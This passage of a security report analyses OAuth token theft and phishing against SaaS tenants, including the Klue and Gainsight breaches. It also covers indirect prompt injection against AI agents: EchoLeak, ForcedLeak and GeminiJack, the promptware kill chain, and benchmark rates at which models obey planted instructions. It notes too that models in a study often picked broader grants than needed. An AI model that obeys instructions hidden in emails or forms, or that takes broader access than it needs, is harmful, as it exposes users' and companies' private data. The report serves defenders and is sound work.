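Vendors' figures from inside companies measure slightly different things. Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) covers 22,332 apps in 21 of its customers' Google Workspace environments. Of these apps, 24.5% held scopes that Google classes as restricted, and 47.2% had gone unused for 90 days. A mail program may need a restricted scope, so the share of unused apps is better evidence of excess access. Material Security's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report* gives the 24.5% as a share of grants, not apps, and counts 20 environments. The company sells a tool for removing such grants.

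Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers people's own rights, the *A* in the formula. The 2.4 million users studied used 4% of their permissions in 90 days. Oso has a product to sell, and some unused permissions are needed for rare events, such as closing the annual accounts. Even so, an agent that inherits an employee's rights will usually inherit many that the employee hardly uses.

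There is less evidence about agents themselves. *SkillScope* (2026) examines 68,312 agent skills, packages that add abilities to an agent, and reports confirmed excess privilege in 6,590, or just under 10%. Excess here means actions beyond the user's task, such as collecting or sending out extra data, so the figure can't be compared directly with the OAuth studies. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP servers and found functions for network access in 1,438 and for controlling the operating system in 1,237. A server that fetches web pages has to use the network, so these counts measure what the servers can do, not how much of it is unnecessary.

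All these studies depend on some idea of how much access is enough, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) shows that there may be no single answer. Xu generated tasks from the way Google's and Microsoft's published permission tables group their calls. A grant is minimal if it is enough for the task and no other sufficient grant permits only part of what it permits. About 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the main set of Google tasks had two or more minimal grants that permitted different things, as with Ruth's nine editable files and 39,000 readable ones.

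Two minimal grants can differ widely in reach. To list and create OAuth permission grants in a Microsoft tenant, an application can use a permission that reaches 11 types of call or one that reaches 355. Both are minimal, and both are at the highest level of Microsoft's own four-level scale. Xu also asked six leading AI models to choose among grants for Microsoft tasks. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions but the one with the narrowest reach in only 74.1%. In 18.1% of decisions, the chosen grant permitted at least twice as many calls as the narrowest one. An agent could therefore pass a test of least privilege and still hold a token with needlessly broad reach. The tasks are artificial, so the percentages don't show how often working agents face such a choice.

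Xu found that software taking the narrowest scope at each step of a task ended up with the smallest grant for the whole task in 98.8% to 99.5% of 23,448 simulated Google workflows. This is reassuring, but those workflows had at most eight steps, and the worry is about the scopes agents accumulate over months of different tasks.

### Why this phase is hard to notice

A company can't see when someone reads its vendor's customer page or an app store listing. Some early probing does reach the company's tenant, such as checks for which account names exist, but Help Net Security describes attackers who disguise these checks to keep them out of the usual Microsoft sign-in records.

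Once an attacker has a token, the SaaS product may keep no useful record of their reconnaissance. In *Modern Kill Chains*, Michal, Levene and Pruce (2024) reported that most SaaS products did not log this activity. They worked for AppOmni, a SaaS security vendor, and drew on logs from 24 services. Their finding is two years old and doesn't apply to every product. Even when logs exist, the victim may not detect the intrusion. Cloudflare had logs of the Drift intruder's queries but still learned of the intrusion from others.

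Mapping is hard to detect because the calls are ordinary. A legitimate reporting program also counts support cases, and a stolen token carries the name of an application that the company approved. *SaaS Attack Techniques* (Aman A., 2026), an article from the security vendor Obsidian, suggests watching for changes in behaviour, such as a sudden jump from an account's normal 50 calls a day to 5,000. That could catch a large export, but mapping a tenant may take only a handful of calls, which would be hard to notice among the usual 50.

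Agents make unusual behaviour harder to define, since Ruth's assistant may search mail on Monday and count customer records on Tuesday because she asked it to. *The modern attack chain* (2026), a Help Net Security article sponsored by Material Security, says that recent attacks and agents working as designed both use a grant to read mail and files and then act elsewhere. A thief who calls the product directly may at least use an unfamiliar network address. If the attacker instead plants instructions that get the agent to explore, the calls come from the vendor's usual servers.

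## How do attackers obtain a working token?

In the published cases, attackers either stole tokens that customers had granted to a legitimate vendor, as at Salesloft, or tricked someone into approving a new token for the attacker. Stealing tokens requires breaking into the vendor but can give access to hundreds of tenants at once. Tricking someone usually gives access to one account at a time, without a break-in.

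### Theft from a token holder: Klue

Klue sells an AI platform that gathers information about its customers' competitors. Its Battlecards app gives sales staff short reference documents on rival products, and customers can connect it to Salesforce and other sales software. In June 2026 an intruder stole the tokens for those connections.

The intruder got in with a credential from 2022. Klue had given it to a third party for a limited pilot, then abandoned the integration without revoking the credential, according to The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it*. Klue has not identified who held it or explained why it still worked four years later.

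Klue hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) says the intruder used a GitHub personal access token. CrowdStrike could not determine how the intruder got it. NHIMG (2026), a group that trains companies to manage machine credentials, treats this token and the pilot credential as the same credential. That fits the account by Huntress (2026), a security company among the victims, of a "long-disused but still active credential" from an abandoned prototype.

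On 11 June the intruder used the token to add code to Klue's integration service, which connects to customers' other products. The code collected access and refresh tokens. Encrypting the stored tokens would probably not have prevented this, because the service has to decrypt a token to use it and the intruder's code was running inside the service.

The intruder then called customers' Salesforce tenants directly. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the earliest activity to 12:56 UTC on 11 June. McCabe and Feminella (2026), in *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft*, describe automated queries that ran for almost 24 hours, including a burst of nearly a thousand in 15 minutes in at least one tenant. They work for ReliaQuest, a security company that saw the activity in its customers' systems. Obsidian Security's *Technical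 Analysis of the Klue Attack* (2026) follows the thefts through four tenants:

| Tenant | First query | Export | What the intruder took |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start of the campaign | Began at once and continued into the next day | About 13.9 million records, the most of the four |
| B | About 3.5 hours later | Began about 30 minutes after the first query | Accounts, contacts, sales opportunities, emails, internal posts and login data |
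| C | About 3.5 hours after A | Began about 6.5 hours after the first query | Only ten types of record, but the largest volume of data |
| D | About 11 hours after A | Began at once and ran overnight for about 12 hours | More than 100 types of record, including support cases, attachments and contracts |

In each tenant, the intruder first requested a list from Salesforce of every type of record the token could access. The intruder then worked mostly by trial and error. Datadog found many failed requests among the successful ones, some for tables too large to return and some for tables the account had no permission to read. Huntress later examined its own stolen files and found that many held only system logs. One had the name of the payment company Stripe in its title but came from an integration Huntress had installed and never used. Huntress concluded that the intruder had exported everything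 accessible without checking whether it was valuable.

In some tenants the intruder also used refresh tokens, so they had presumably taken the application's secret too, unless the application didn't need one.

Salesforce warned Klue on 12 June, and Klue disabled the affected parts of its service and the GitHub token the same morning. That limited the thefts to about a day, compared with at least ten days in the Drift case. Klue's customers had seen no consent screen or login prompt. They received a general alert on 13 June that didn't identify those affected, and on 16 June some Huntress staff received an email headed "top secret email" with a 48-hour deadline to reply.

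Klue disabled its connections to nine products: Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Zoom, Gong, Chorus, Clari, Google Drive and Slack. *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from FINRA, the regulator of American brokerage firms, says the intruder stole tokens for the same nine. But the intruder may not have used every stolen token, and companies' reports of stolen data mainly concern Salesforce and, to a lesser extent, Gong, which records and analyses sales calls. At Huntress, the intruder saw only information about the company's own employees in Gong. Gong's *Klue Security Incident* (2026) reports no direct impact on customers' call recordings or transcripts.

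Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales notes from Salesforce, but no passwords. The support cases taken from tenant D could be more dangerous, since Cloudflare's support cases contained 104 working tokens. FINRA counts more than a dozen companies that have confirmed an impact, many of them security firms. An extortion group has claimed 195 companies, and Klue has not published a total.

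### Who attacked Klue?

The best-supported suspect is Icarus, an extortion group that says it has been active since 28 April 2026. The emails to Huntress gave a contact address on Session, a messaging service, that matched the one on Icarus's website. The sender corrected the address 38 minutes later, and the website later changed to the corrected one. On 22 June Icarus published data that Huntress confirmed was consistent with what it had lost. This proves that Icarus had the data, but it is slightly weaker evidence that Icarus carried out the break-in, because criminals also buy stolen data from one another. Huntress has "high confidence" that Icarus was responsible for the break-in.

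On 21 June a Telegram account using the name ShinyHunters also claimed the attack. McCabe and Feminella could not verify who ran the account, and the claim included Icarus's contact address. The passages they quote match, word for word, a notice that Icarus had posted on its own site two days earlier, so anyone could have copied them. The ShinyHunters name also doesn't reliably show who is using it. *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (Krebs, 2026) describes how control of the name passed from a group in France to a teenager in Jordan as police arrested the original members. Dutch police arrested another suspect in September 2026, and Jordan had detained the teenager by early October.

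Microsoft calls the Klue intruder Storm-3138. It discusses the breach alongside other campaigns whose methods are commonly associated with ShinyHunters, but similar methods don't show the same people were involved, especially once those methods are well known. Storm-3138 is probably whoever was behind Icarus, although Microsoft doesn't make that connection in its account.

On 25 June Klue told customers that Icarus was taking steps to delete the stolen data, but that a second group had obtained some of it through a mistake by Icarus's operator. This second group, the source of the figure of 195, demanded its own payments. Icarus asked Klue to tell customers not to pay.

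### Approval by telephone: the false Data Loader

In the telephone campaign by the group the FBI calls UNC6040, the attackers used a modified copy of Data Loader, Salesforce's own program for moving large numbers of records in and out of a tenant. A caller posing as IT support guided an employee to the real Salesforce page for connecting applications and got the employee to give the copy a genuine approval. According to Google, the application had a different name or branding from the real Data Loader. An employee might have noticed the difference, but the caller could explain it.

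Once approved, the application could call Salesforce with the employee's rights, so an administrator's approval exposed far more than a sales representative's. The token went straight to the attacker's own application, so the attacker did not need to break into a vendor.

The deception took place on the phone, so filters that look for malware or fake login pages had little to detect. The FBI reports that in some cases, callers asked employees for their passwords and multi-factor codes, then used them to add the application themselves.

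Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) discloses that in June 2025 similar activity hit one of Google's own corporate Salesforce tenants, which held contact information and other data. Some victims did not receive extortion demands until several months after the call. Google thinks the delay could mean that UNC6040 had a partner who handled the extortion.

### Device-code phishing and EvilTokens

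OAuth has a separate sign-in method for televisions and other devices without a convenient keyboard. The television requests a short code from the sign-in service and displays it. The owner opens the provider's sign-in page on a phone, enters the code and signs in. The service then issues tokens to the television.

In device-code phishing, the attacker requests a sign-in code, as the television would, and sends it to the victim with a pretext for entering it. If Ruth's employer used Microsoft 365, she might get a message about a document, follow a link to Microsoft's real sign-in page, enter the code and complete her usual second check. Microsoft would then issue the tokens to the attacker. Checking the web address wouldn't protect Ruth, and neither would a security key that refuses to work on imitation sites, because the page is real.

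Device codes normally expire after 15 minutes, which used to make it hard to attack many people at once. In 2026 Microsoft observed a widespread campaign that got around this limit by generating codes automatically. The campaign succeeded more often than earlier device-code attacks, and Microsoft links it to EvilTokens, a phishing kit that criminals can rent. According to WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, the kit's sellers advertised it on Telegram, and attackers have used it since at least February 2026.

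Customers of such a service need little skill. Cisco Talos, a security research group, examined a control panel called ARToken, which shares infrastructure with EvilTokens. Besides phishing, the panel lets customers read a victim's mail, commit payment fraud by email and copy files from SharePoint. mnemonic's *EvilTokens* reports that recent campaigns ran partly on reputable hosting services, including Cloudflare's, so blocking servers by reputation is less effective.

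Okta cites a count by Push Security, a browser security company, that found 15 times as many device-code attacks on Microsoft 365 users as at the start of the year. In April, ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, reported a 37-fold rise and at least 11 phishing kits. Both growth figures are multiples, so they don't show how many people lost accounts. A technique that was rare in 2025 could grow 37-fold and still be a small part of all phishing.

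Okta and another security company, Proofpoint, have seen signs that some established criminals are switching to device-code phishing from "adversary-in-the-middle" phishing, in which a fake login page passes the victim's password and second authentication factor to the real one. This shift is better evidence that device-code phishing works. With device codes, attackers don't have to build a convincing fake page.

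### CoPhish: a consent request behind a Microsoft address

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets customers build their own agents. Microsoft hosts these agents, so a link to one leads to a Microsoft address even if an attacker built it. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) shows how an attacker could use such an agent to collect tokens. Datadog presented this as research and reported no victims.

The victim follows a link to a page that resembles Microsoft's other Copilot products and clicks its login button. The agent's builder chooses where that button leads, in this case to a consent request for the attacker's application. If the victim approves, a genuine Microsoft service displays a number to enter in the chat, which is a normal part of signing in to these agents. The agent then works as expected, but it has also sent the victim's token to the attacker. The token was sent from Microsoft's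 servers, so a company that monitors the victim's web traffic would see no connection to an unfamiliar site.

The agent makes the request look legitimate, but the attack still depends on what the victim is allowed to approve. In 2020 Microsoft gave organisations a setting that stops users from approving unverified applications from outside the organisation. In July 2025 it introduced a default policy that requires an administrator's approval before an application can read or change all the files and sites a user can access.

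Datadog found two gaps in that policy. Users could still let applications registered in their own tenant access their email, chats, calendars and OneNote notebooks, and by default every member of a tenant can register an application. An attacker who already controlled one employee's account could therefore register an application and trick a colleague into approving it. The policy also doesn't apply to certain administrators, who can approve any delegated permission for any application, including one from outside the tenant. An attacker with no access to the tenant could therefore target them directly.

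When Datadog published, Microsoft had already announced a further change, due days later in late October 2025. It would close the first gap except for OneNote, but it would not affect administrators. Microsoft described CoPhish as social engineering but also promised changes to its products, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*.

During the same research, Datadog noticed that some changes to an agent's settings did not produce the expected log entries, and it reported four such events to Microsoft. In a follow-up, Datadog Security Labs found that two of the four were again not being logged consistently. An administrator watching for changes to an existing agent may therefore miss one.

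### Why multi-factor authentication does not stop these attacks

Multi-factor authentication checks that the person signing in is who they claim to be. In the cases above, the right person had signed in. The check doesn't cover what happens to the token afterwards, or who controls the application that receives it.

| Route | When the victim passes the check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
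| Theft from a vendor | When first connecting the vendor, perhaps years earlier | Who is using the token now |
| False Data Loader | When signing in to Salesforce, before or during the call | Who controls the application |
| Device code | During the attack, on the provider's own page | Whose device will receive the tokens |
| CoPhish | During the attack, if not already signed in | Where the agent sends the token |

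A company could require the check more often, but this would not have helped Klue's customers, because their tokens were meant to work without anyone present. In the device-code attack, a second check might reassure the victim, because it would look the same as usual.

Multi-factor authentication still stops an attacker who has only a password, which is one reason attackers go after tokens. It also explains why some UNC6040 callers had to ask for authentication codes.

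### Did anyone exploit a vulnerability?

The platforms generally deny that their own products were at fault. Martin's *OAuth Hacks Return* quotes Salesforce's statement of 17 June that the Klue issue "does not arise from a vulnerability within the Salesforce platform". Microsoft reached the same conclusion about the Salesforce thefts from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and Gong said that its own products had not been breached.

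The platforms appear to be right if "vulnerability" has its usual meaning of a flaw that the maker can fix with a patch. Nobody has shown that Salesforce's code was faulty. It accepted valid tokens, as OAuth requires. Klue had left active an old credential that could be used to change its code, and in the telephone campaign employees had approved an application that they should have refused. Salesforce also deserves credit for noticing the Klue thefts and warning the company.

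An attack can include exploitation without a software flaw. The 2011 kill chain already counted fooling a user as exploitation, which covers the false Data Loader, device-code phishing and CoPhish. Klue's customers are harder to classify, because nobody fooled them and their software had no known flaw. But the intruder did gain use of their tokens, and a customer reconstructing the attack needs to date that step even if there is nothing to patch.

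The platforms' statements also leave out default settings, which the platforms choose. The clearest example is Microsoft's consent policy, where a request for all of a user's files that could succeed under the old default could fail after the default changed in July 2025, even though no one had fixed a bug. Similarly, ThaiCERT advises organisations to switch off device codes where they aren't needed, but each organisation still has to find out that the feature exists and whether anything depends on it.

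Klue's customers could have limited which network addresses its connection was used from. Obsidian notes that many vendors publish the addresses they connect from so that customers can block all others. Klue's app normally connected from Google's cloud and the intruder's queries came from elsewhere, so such a rule would probably have blocked them. But the intruder could already run code inside Klue's service and might have evaded the rule by sending the queries from there.

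Stricter defaults have drawbacks. Employees who can't approve an application themselves have to wait for an administrator, and a busy administrator may approve requests without much thought. The defaults also give attackers more reason to target administrators, who are exempt from Microsoft's consent policy and can grant access to far more than one mailbox.

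## How can an agent be misused without stealing its token?

An attacker doesn't need a copy of a token if the agent that holds it will follow the attacker's instructions. Suppose a stranger sends Ruth an email about a pump order, with instructions for her AI sales assistant hidden in the text. When Ruth asks the assistant to summarise her morning's mail, it reads the message, looks up the company's customers and emails the list to the stranger.

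The token stays on the vendor's server throughout. Ruth sees no consent screen, because the assistant already has the access it needs. The customer database receives an ordinary request from the vendor's usual address, so an address restriction would not block it, though one would probably have blocked the Klue intruder's queries.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The textbook example is a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler could write to the folder that held the billing records, and users could choose the file in which it saved its output. A user with no access to the billing records could name the billing file, and the compiler would overwrite it because nobody had checked whether the user had the right to write there.

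The sales assistant is in the same position, and it is easier to confuse. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a review of how attackers construct injections, divides what a model reads into the application's standing instructions, the user's message, and data such as emails, documents and tool results. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious text. In indirect injection, as in the attack on Ruth's assistant, the attacker plants the text in data that the model reads while handling someone else's request. AI developers generally give data no authority to issue instructions, but models learn this rule only in training and don't follow it reliably.

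Databases have a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equally dependable separation. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison also understates the damage. SQL injection usually affects one database, while an attacker who injects instructions into an agent can use all of its permissions and tools, within the limits of its tokens' effective access.

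### Three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has a simple test for whether an attacker could steal data this way. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, lists three conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

- The system has access to private data.
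- It reads text that an attacker may have written.
- It has some way to send data out.

Ruth's assistant meets all three conditions. The last is the easiest to overlook, because an assistant that can't send mail may still be able to put an image in its answer. The user's browser then requests the image from the web address in the answer, which can contain stolen data.

In principle, removing any one condition prevents the theft. Stevens's design, for example, lets data leave by email only if the employee approves the message. Injected instructions could still do other damage, such as altering records that the agent is free to edit.

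### EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and GeminiJack

In 2025 researchers demonstrated such thefts against AI assistants from Microsoft, Salesforce and Google.

Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email. The attacker puts instructions for Copilot in an email about a subject employees often ask about, such as leave of absence, and sends it to an employee. The employee doesn't have to open the email. When they later ask Copilot about leave, it finds the email, follows the instructions and sends private information from earlier chats to the attacker's server. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for links and images, and a browser rule that should have kept the data from leaving.

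Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* found no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft stated that attackers had not accessed users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls it a "real-world" exploit because it affected a real product, though it has no known victims.

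ForcedLeak was a vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Many companies have a web form for potential customers, and Salesforce saves each entry as a sales lead. Noma Security, an AI security company, found that an outsider could put instructions in the form. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the lead, the agent would follow them and could send out customer contacts, sales information and internal messages. The data left through a web domain that Salesforce trusted but whose registration had expired. Brodt and colleagues report that the domain cost $5 to buy.

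According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce began restricting Agentforce to a list of trusted web addresses on 8 September. Salesforce also secured the expired domain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes what an attacker could have stolen. It mentions no victims, but it doesn't quote anyone saying there were none.

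Noma found a similar weakness, GeminiJack, in Google's Gemini Enterprise, which lets employees search their company's mail, calendars and documents together. The attacker sends an email or calendar invitation, or shares a document, with hidden instructions. When an employee's routine search retrieves that item, Gemini searches the company's connected data sources for whatever the attacker asked for. The results reach the attacker in the web address of an image.

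Noma reported GeminiJack in June 2025, and Google had fixed it by November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise retrieves and indexes data, and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness. In SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Noma's Sasi Levi says that Google hasn't disclosed the technical details, so outsiders can't easily judge how complete the fix is. Noma demonstrated the theft on video, and SC Media mentions no real victims.

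The list of trusted addresses blocks one way to send data out, but an attacker can still inject instructions. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce describes the list as protection "after a successful prompt injection". Noma's Alon Tron, quoted by Dataconomy, said that the patches worked but that Salesforce was still trying to fix the root cause.

In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* reported further flaws, now patched, in Agentforce and Copilot. Attackers could again plant instructions through a form, but this time the agent sent the data by email, so a list of trusted web addresses would presumably not have helped.

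Google doesn't expect a final fix either. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), writing for the company's AI security team, says indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have also said publicly that prompt injection can be contained but not solved.

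### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues think the term "prompt injection" has come to cover too much. It names the way in, they argue, while recent attacks go on to do many of the things that malware does. They call the malicious input "promptware" and divide an attack into seven stages:

| Stage | What happens | Nearest of the four phases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial access | The application reads the attacker's text, for example in an email | Exploitation |
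| 2. Privilege escalation | The model drops a restriction that came from its training or the application's instructions (jailbreaking) | Exploitation |
| 3. Reconnaissance | The model looks for files, tools and other agents that the attack could use | Reconnaissance |
| 4. Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions, in stored documents or the agent's memory | Persistence |
| 5. Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | None of its own |
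| 6. Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | Expansion |
| 7. Actions on objective | The agent leaks data, sends messages, moves money or runs code | None |

Attackers may skip stages, combine them or run several at once, and Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are not always sharp. The main dependency is that command and control requires persistence, because the attacker can't keep steering an agent that no longer retains the instructions.

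In the promptware model, "privilege escalation" means getting the language model to do something it would otherwise refuse, while the token's rights stay the same. In ordinary computing, the term means gaining the rights of a more powerful account. An attack on a SaaS-connected agent may not need this step, because searching mail and looking up customers are part of the agent's normal work. Brodt and colleagues accept that initial access may be enough if the injected instructions involve only things the model would do anyway.

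Reconnaissance comes after access in this kind of attack, because the attacker relies on the injected text to carry it out. The attacker may not know which application will read the text. Instructions on a web page, for example, could reach any assistant that visits the page. The Drift intruder held a token and could look around each Salesforce tenant directly. An attacker who has only planted text can't do that, so the text has to direct the model to find out what is available and choose the next step.

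Many attacks skip this stage because an attacker who knows the target product can work out every step while writing the text. That takes preparation. In ForcedLeak, for example, someone had to notice that a trusted domain had expired. Such preparation counts as reconnaissance before access in the four-phase scheme, but not as reconnaissance in the promptware model.

### How many stages do known attacks have?

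Brodt and colleagues applied their model to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026:

| Period | Incidents and studies | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Average number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

The paper gives inconsistent totals for attacks with four or more stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 in the list of incidents. The total of 15 includes only attacks from 2025 and January 2026.

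Attacks got longer, but most of the growth came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on only three cases. Brodt and colleagues describe the 36 attacks as prominent but give no rule for choosing them. Researchers are also more likely to publish an attack that does something new, so the trend may partly reflect what gets published. Only eight of the 36 involve what the paper classes as enterprise tools, such as Copilot and Agentforce. The others include attacks on coding assistants, browsers and a cryptocurrency agent.

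The totals also depend on broad definitions. The paper counts persistence as one of the four stages in each of EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and GeminiJack because the planted email, form entry or document stays where the agent can find it again. If this weak form of persistence were not counted, five of the 22 longer attacks, including these three, would drop to three stages. In ten of the 36 cases, the privilege escalation consists of overriding earlier instructions, which Damianakis and Psounis would treat as part of the injection.

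Reconnaissance appears only once, in a study from August 2024 in which a malicious prompt was used to examine an application and decide what to do next. Remote control through prompts appears twice. In October 2024 a researcher had ChatGPT save instructions to keep checking GitHub for new commands, and in January 2026 the Reprompt attack had Microsoft Copilot fetch new instructions from a server during a session. Brodt and colleagues don't count some other attacks that gained remote control by installing ordinary malware, because that malware runs outside the language model.

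Most of these attacks are less flexible than token theft because the attacker writes the text, plants it and then waits for someone to trigger it. With a stolen token, the Drift intruder could change plans between logins to Cloudflare's tenant.

### How often do injections succeed against current models?

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests 22 models as agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with malicious instructions added to the material. PromptArmor, a security company, bases the instructions on attacks that its own researchers have found. These are seven of the results:

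| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Across the first 21 models that PromptArmor tested, 34.9% of attacks succeeded. The margins of error for neighbouring models near the top overlap, so their exact order is uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. A newer version isn't always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, which had a rate of 31.4%, although Grok's rate fell from 91.4% in version 4.5 to 33.3% in version 4.7. PromptArmor set out to find attacks that work on leading models and advertises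 its high success rates, so a typical attacker would probably succeed less often.

Developers' own tests can give much lower figures. Digital Applied (2026) cites the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in which attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark by Gray Swan. The figures from Digital Applied and PromptArmor aren't comparable, because a coding agent and an office agent read different material and have different tools.

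The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and reached 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

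If every attempt had the same independent chance of success *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 17.8%, this comes to 98% after only 20 attempts. The measured figure was much lower even after 200, so the attempts were not independent. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some test scenarios and kept failing in others.

An attacker can still improve the odds by sending many emails, which costs almost nothing. At Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 2.4%, the formula gives a 52% chance that at least one of 30 emails would work. That is probably too high if the emails are similar, because they would tend to fail together, but an attacker could vary them.

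Benchmarks may miss some important attacks. Damianakis and Psounis found that widely used benchmarks cover only some of the known ways to construct an injection. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest, attackers who could adapt their methods favoured some of the techniques that benchmarks use least. Only about 2% of the distinct entries in that contest and one other succeeded, but contestants could keep trying.

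### Have criminals used these attacks?

EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and GeminiJack show that outsiders could have stolen data from widely used products, but none has a confirmed victim. Dozens of companies, however, have confirmed that the Drift or Klue token thefts affected them. Most of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues reviewed are also researchers' demonstrations. In one that did cost money, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000 in November 2024, though this was a public game that invited people to try.

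Google searched an archive of the public web for known kinds of injection, and most of what it found was website owners' experiments or pranks. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But Google saw few advanced attacks, such as the data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers concluded that attackers were not yet using that research at scale. Damianakis and Psounis cite another scan that found just over 12,000 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 100,000.

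These scans couldn't have found an attack like EchoLeak, because a web archive wouldn't contain a company's email, private documents or sales leads. Google notes that its archive also leaves out major social media sites. Inside a company, data theft by prompt injection could go unnoticed because the calls look like the agent's normal work.

Still, the Drift and Klue intruders also used valid tokens, and those thefts were discovered within days or weeks, in Klue's case partly through demands for money. If criminals were stealing SaaS data by injection on a similar scale, some victims would probably have come forward.

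There are signs that criminals are preparing. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several websites, which Forcepoint takes as a sign of organised tooling. The article adds that neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools for indirect injection on closed criminal forums, including some that use calendar invitations. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports subscriptions from around $150 a month. These advertisements don't prove that the tools work or that anyone has used them to steal a company's data.

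## How do attackers keep their access?

A stolen token may keep working for years. An attacker can also add something to the tenant, such as an application or an account, that still works after the stolen token stops working. If the attacker instead steers an agent with planted text, that text may stay in a document or in the agent's memory and influence the agent again. Each of these needs its own cleanup, and changing the victim's password may not affect any of them.

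### The Gainsight tokens

Gainsight sells software that companies use to look after their existing customers. It has about 1,000 customers, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit by yet another third-party vendor breach*, and offers them a connection to Salesforce. In November 2025, attackers used tokens for that connection, all more than two years old, to get into customers' Salesforce tenants.

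Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks* reports that the attackers tested about 250 tokens in bulk on 22 October to see which still worked, then used the working ones from 16 to 19 November. On 19 November, Salesforce noticed requests that carried Gainsight's tokens but did not come from Gainsight's applications or network addresses. Salesforce revoked every active token for the connection and temporarily removed the connector from its app store.

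Mogilevsky (2025), in *Salesforce Revokes Gainsight App Tokens*, dates the test to 23 October, though the discrepancy may only reflect time zones. He works for Astrix, which sells security for machine credentials. He describes trial exports from 16 November, then bulk extraction on 18 and 19 November with a tool apparently made for fetching data from many tenants. The attackers waited more than three weeks between the test and the first export, perhaps because the tokens had already lasted for years and they felt no urgency.

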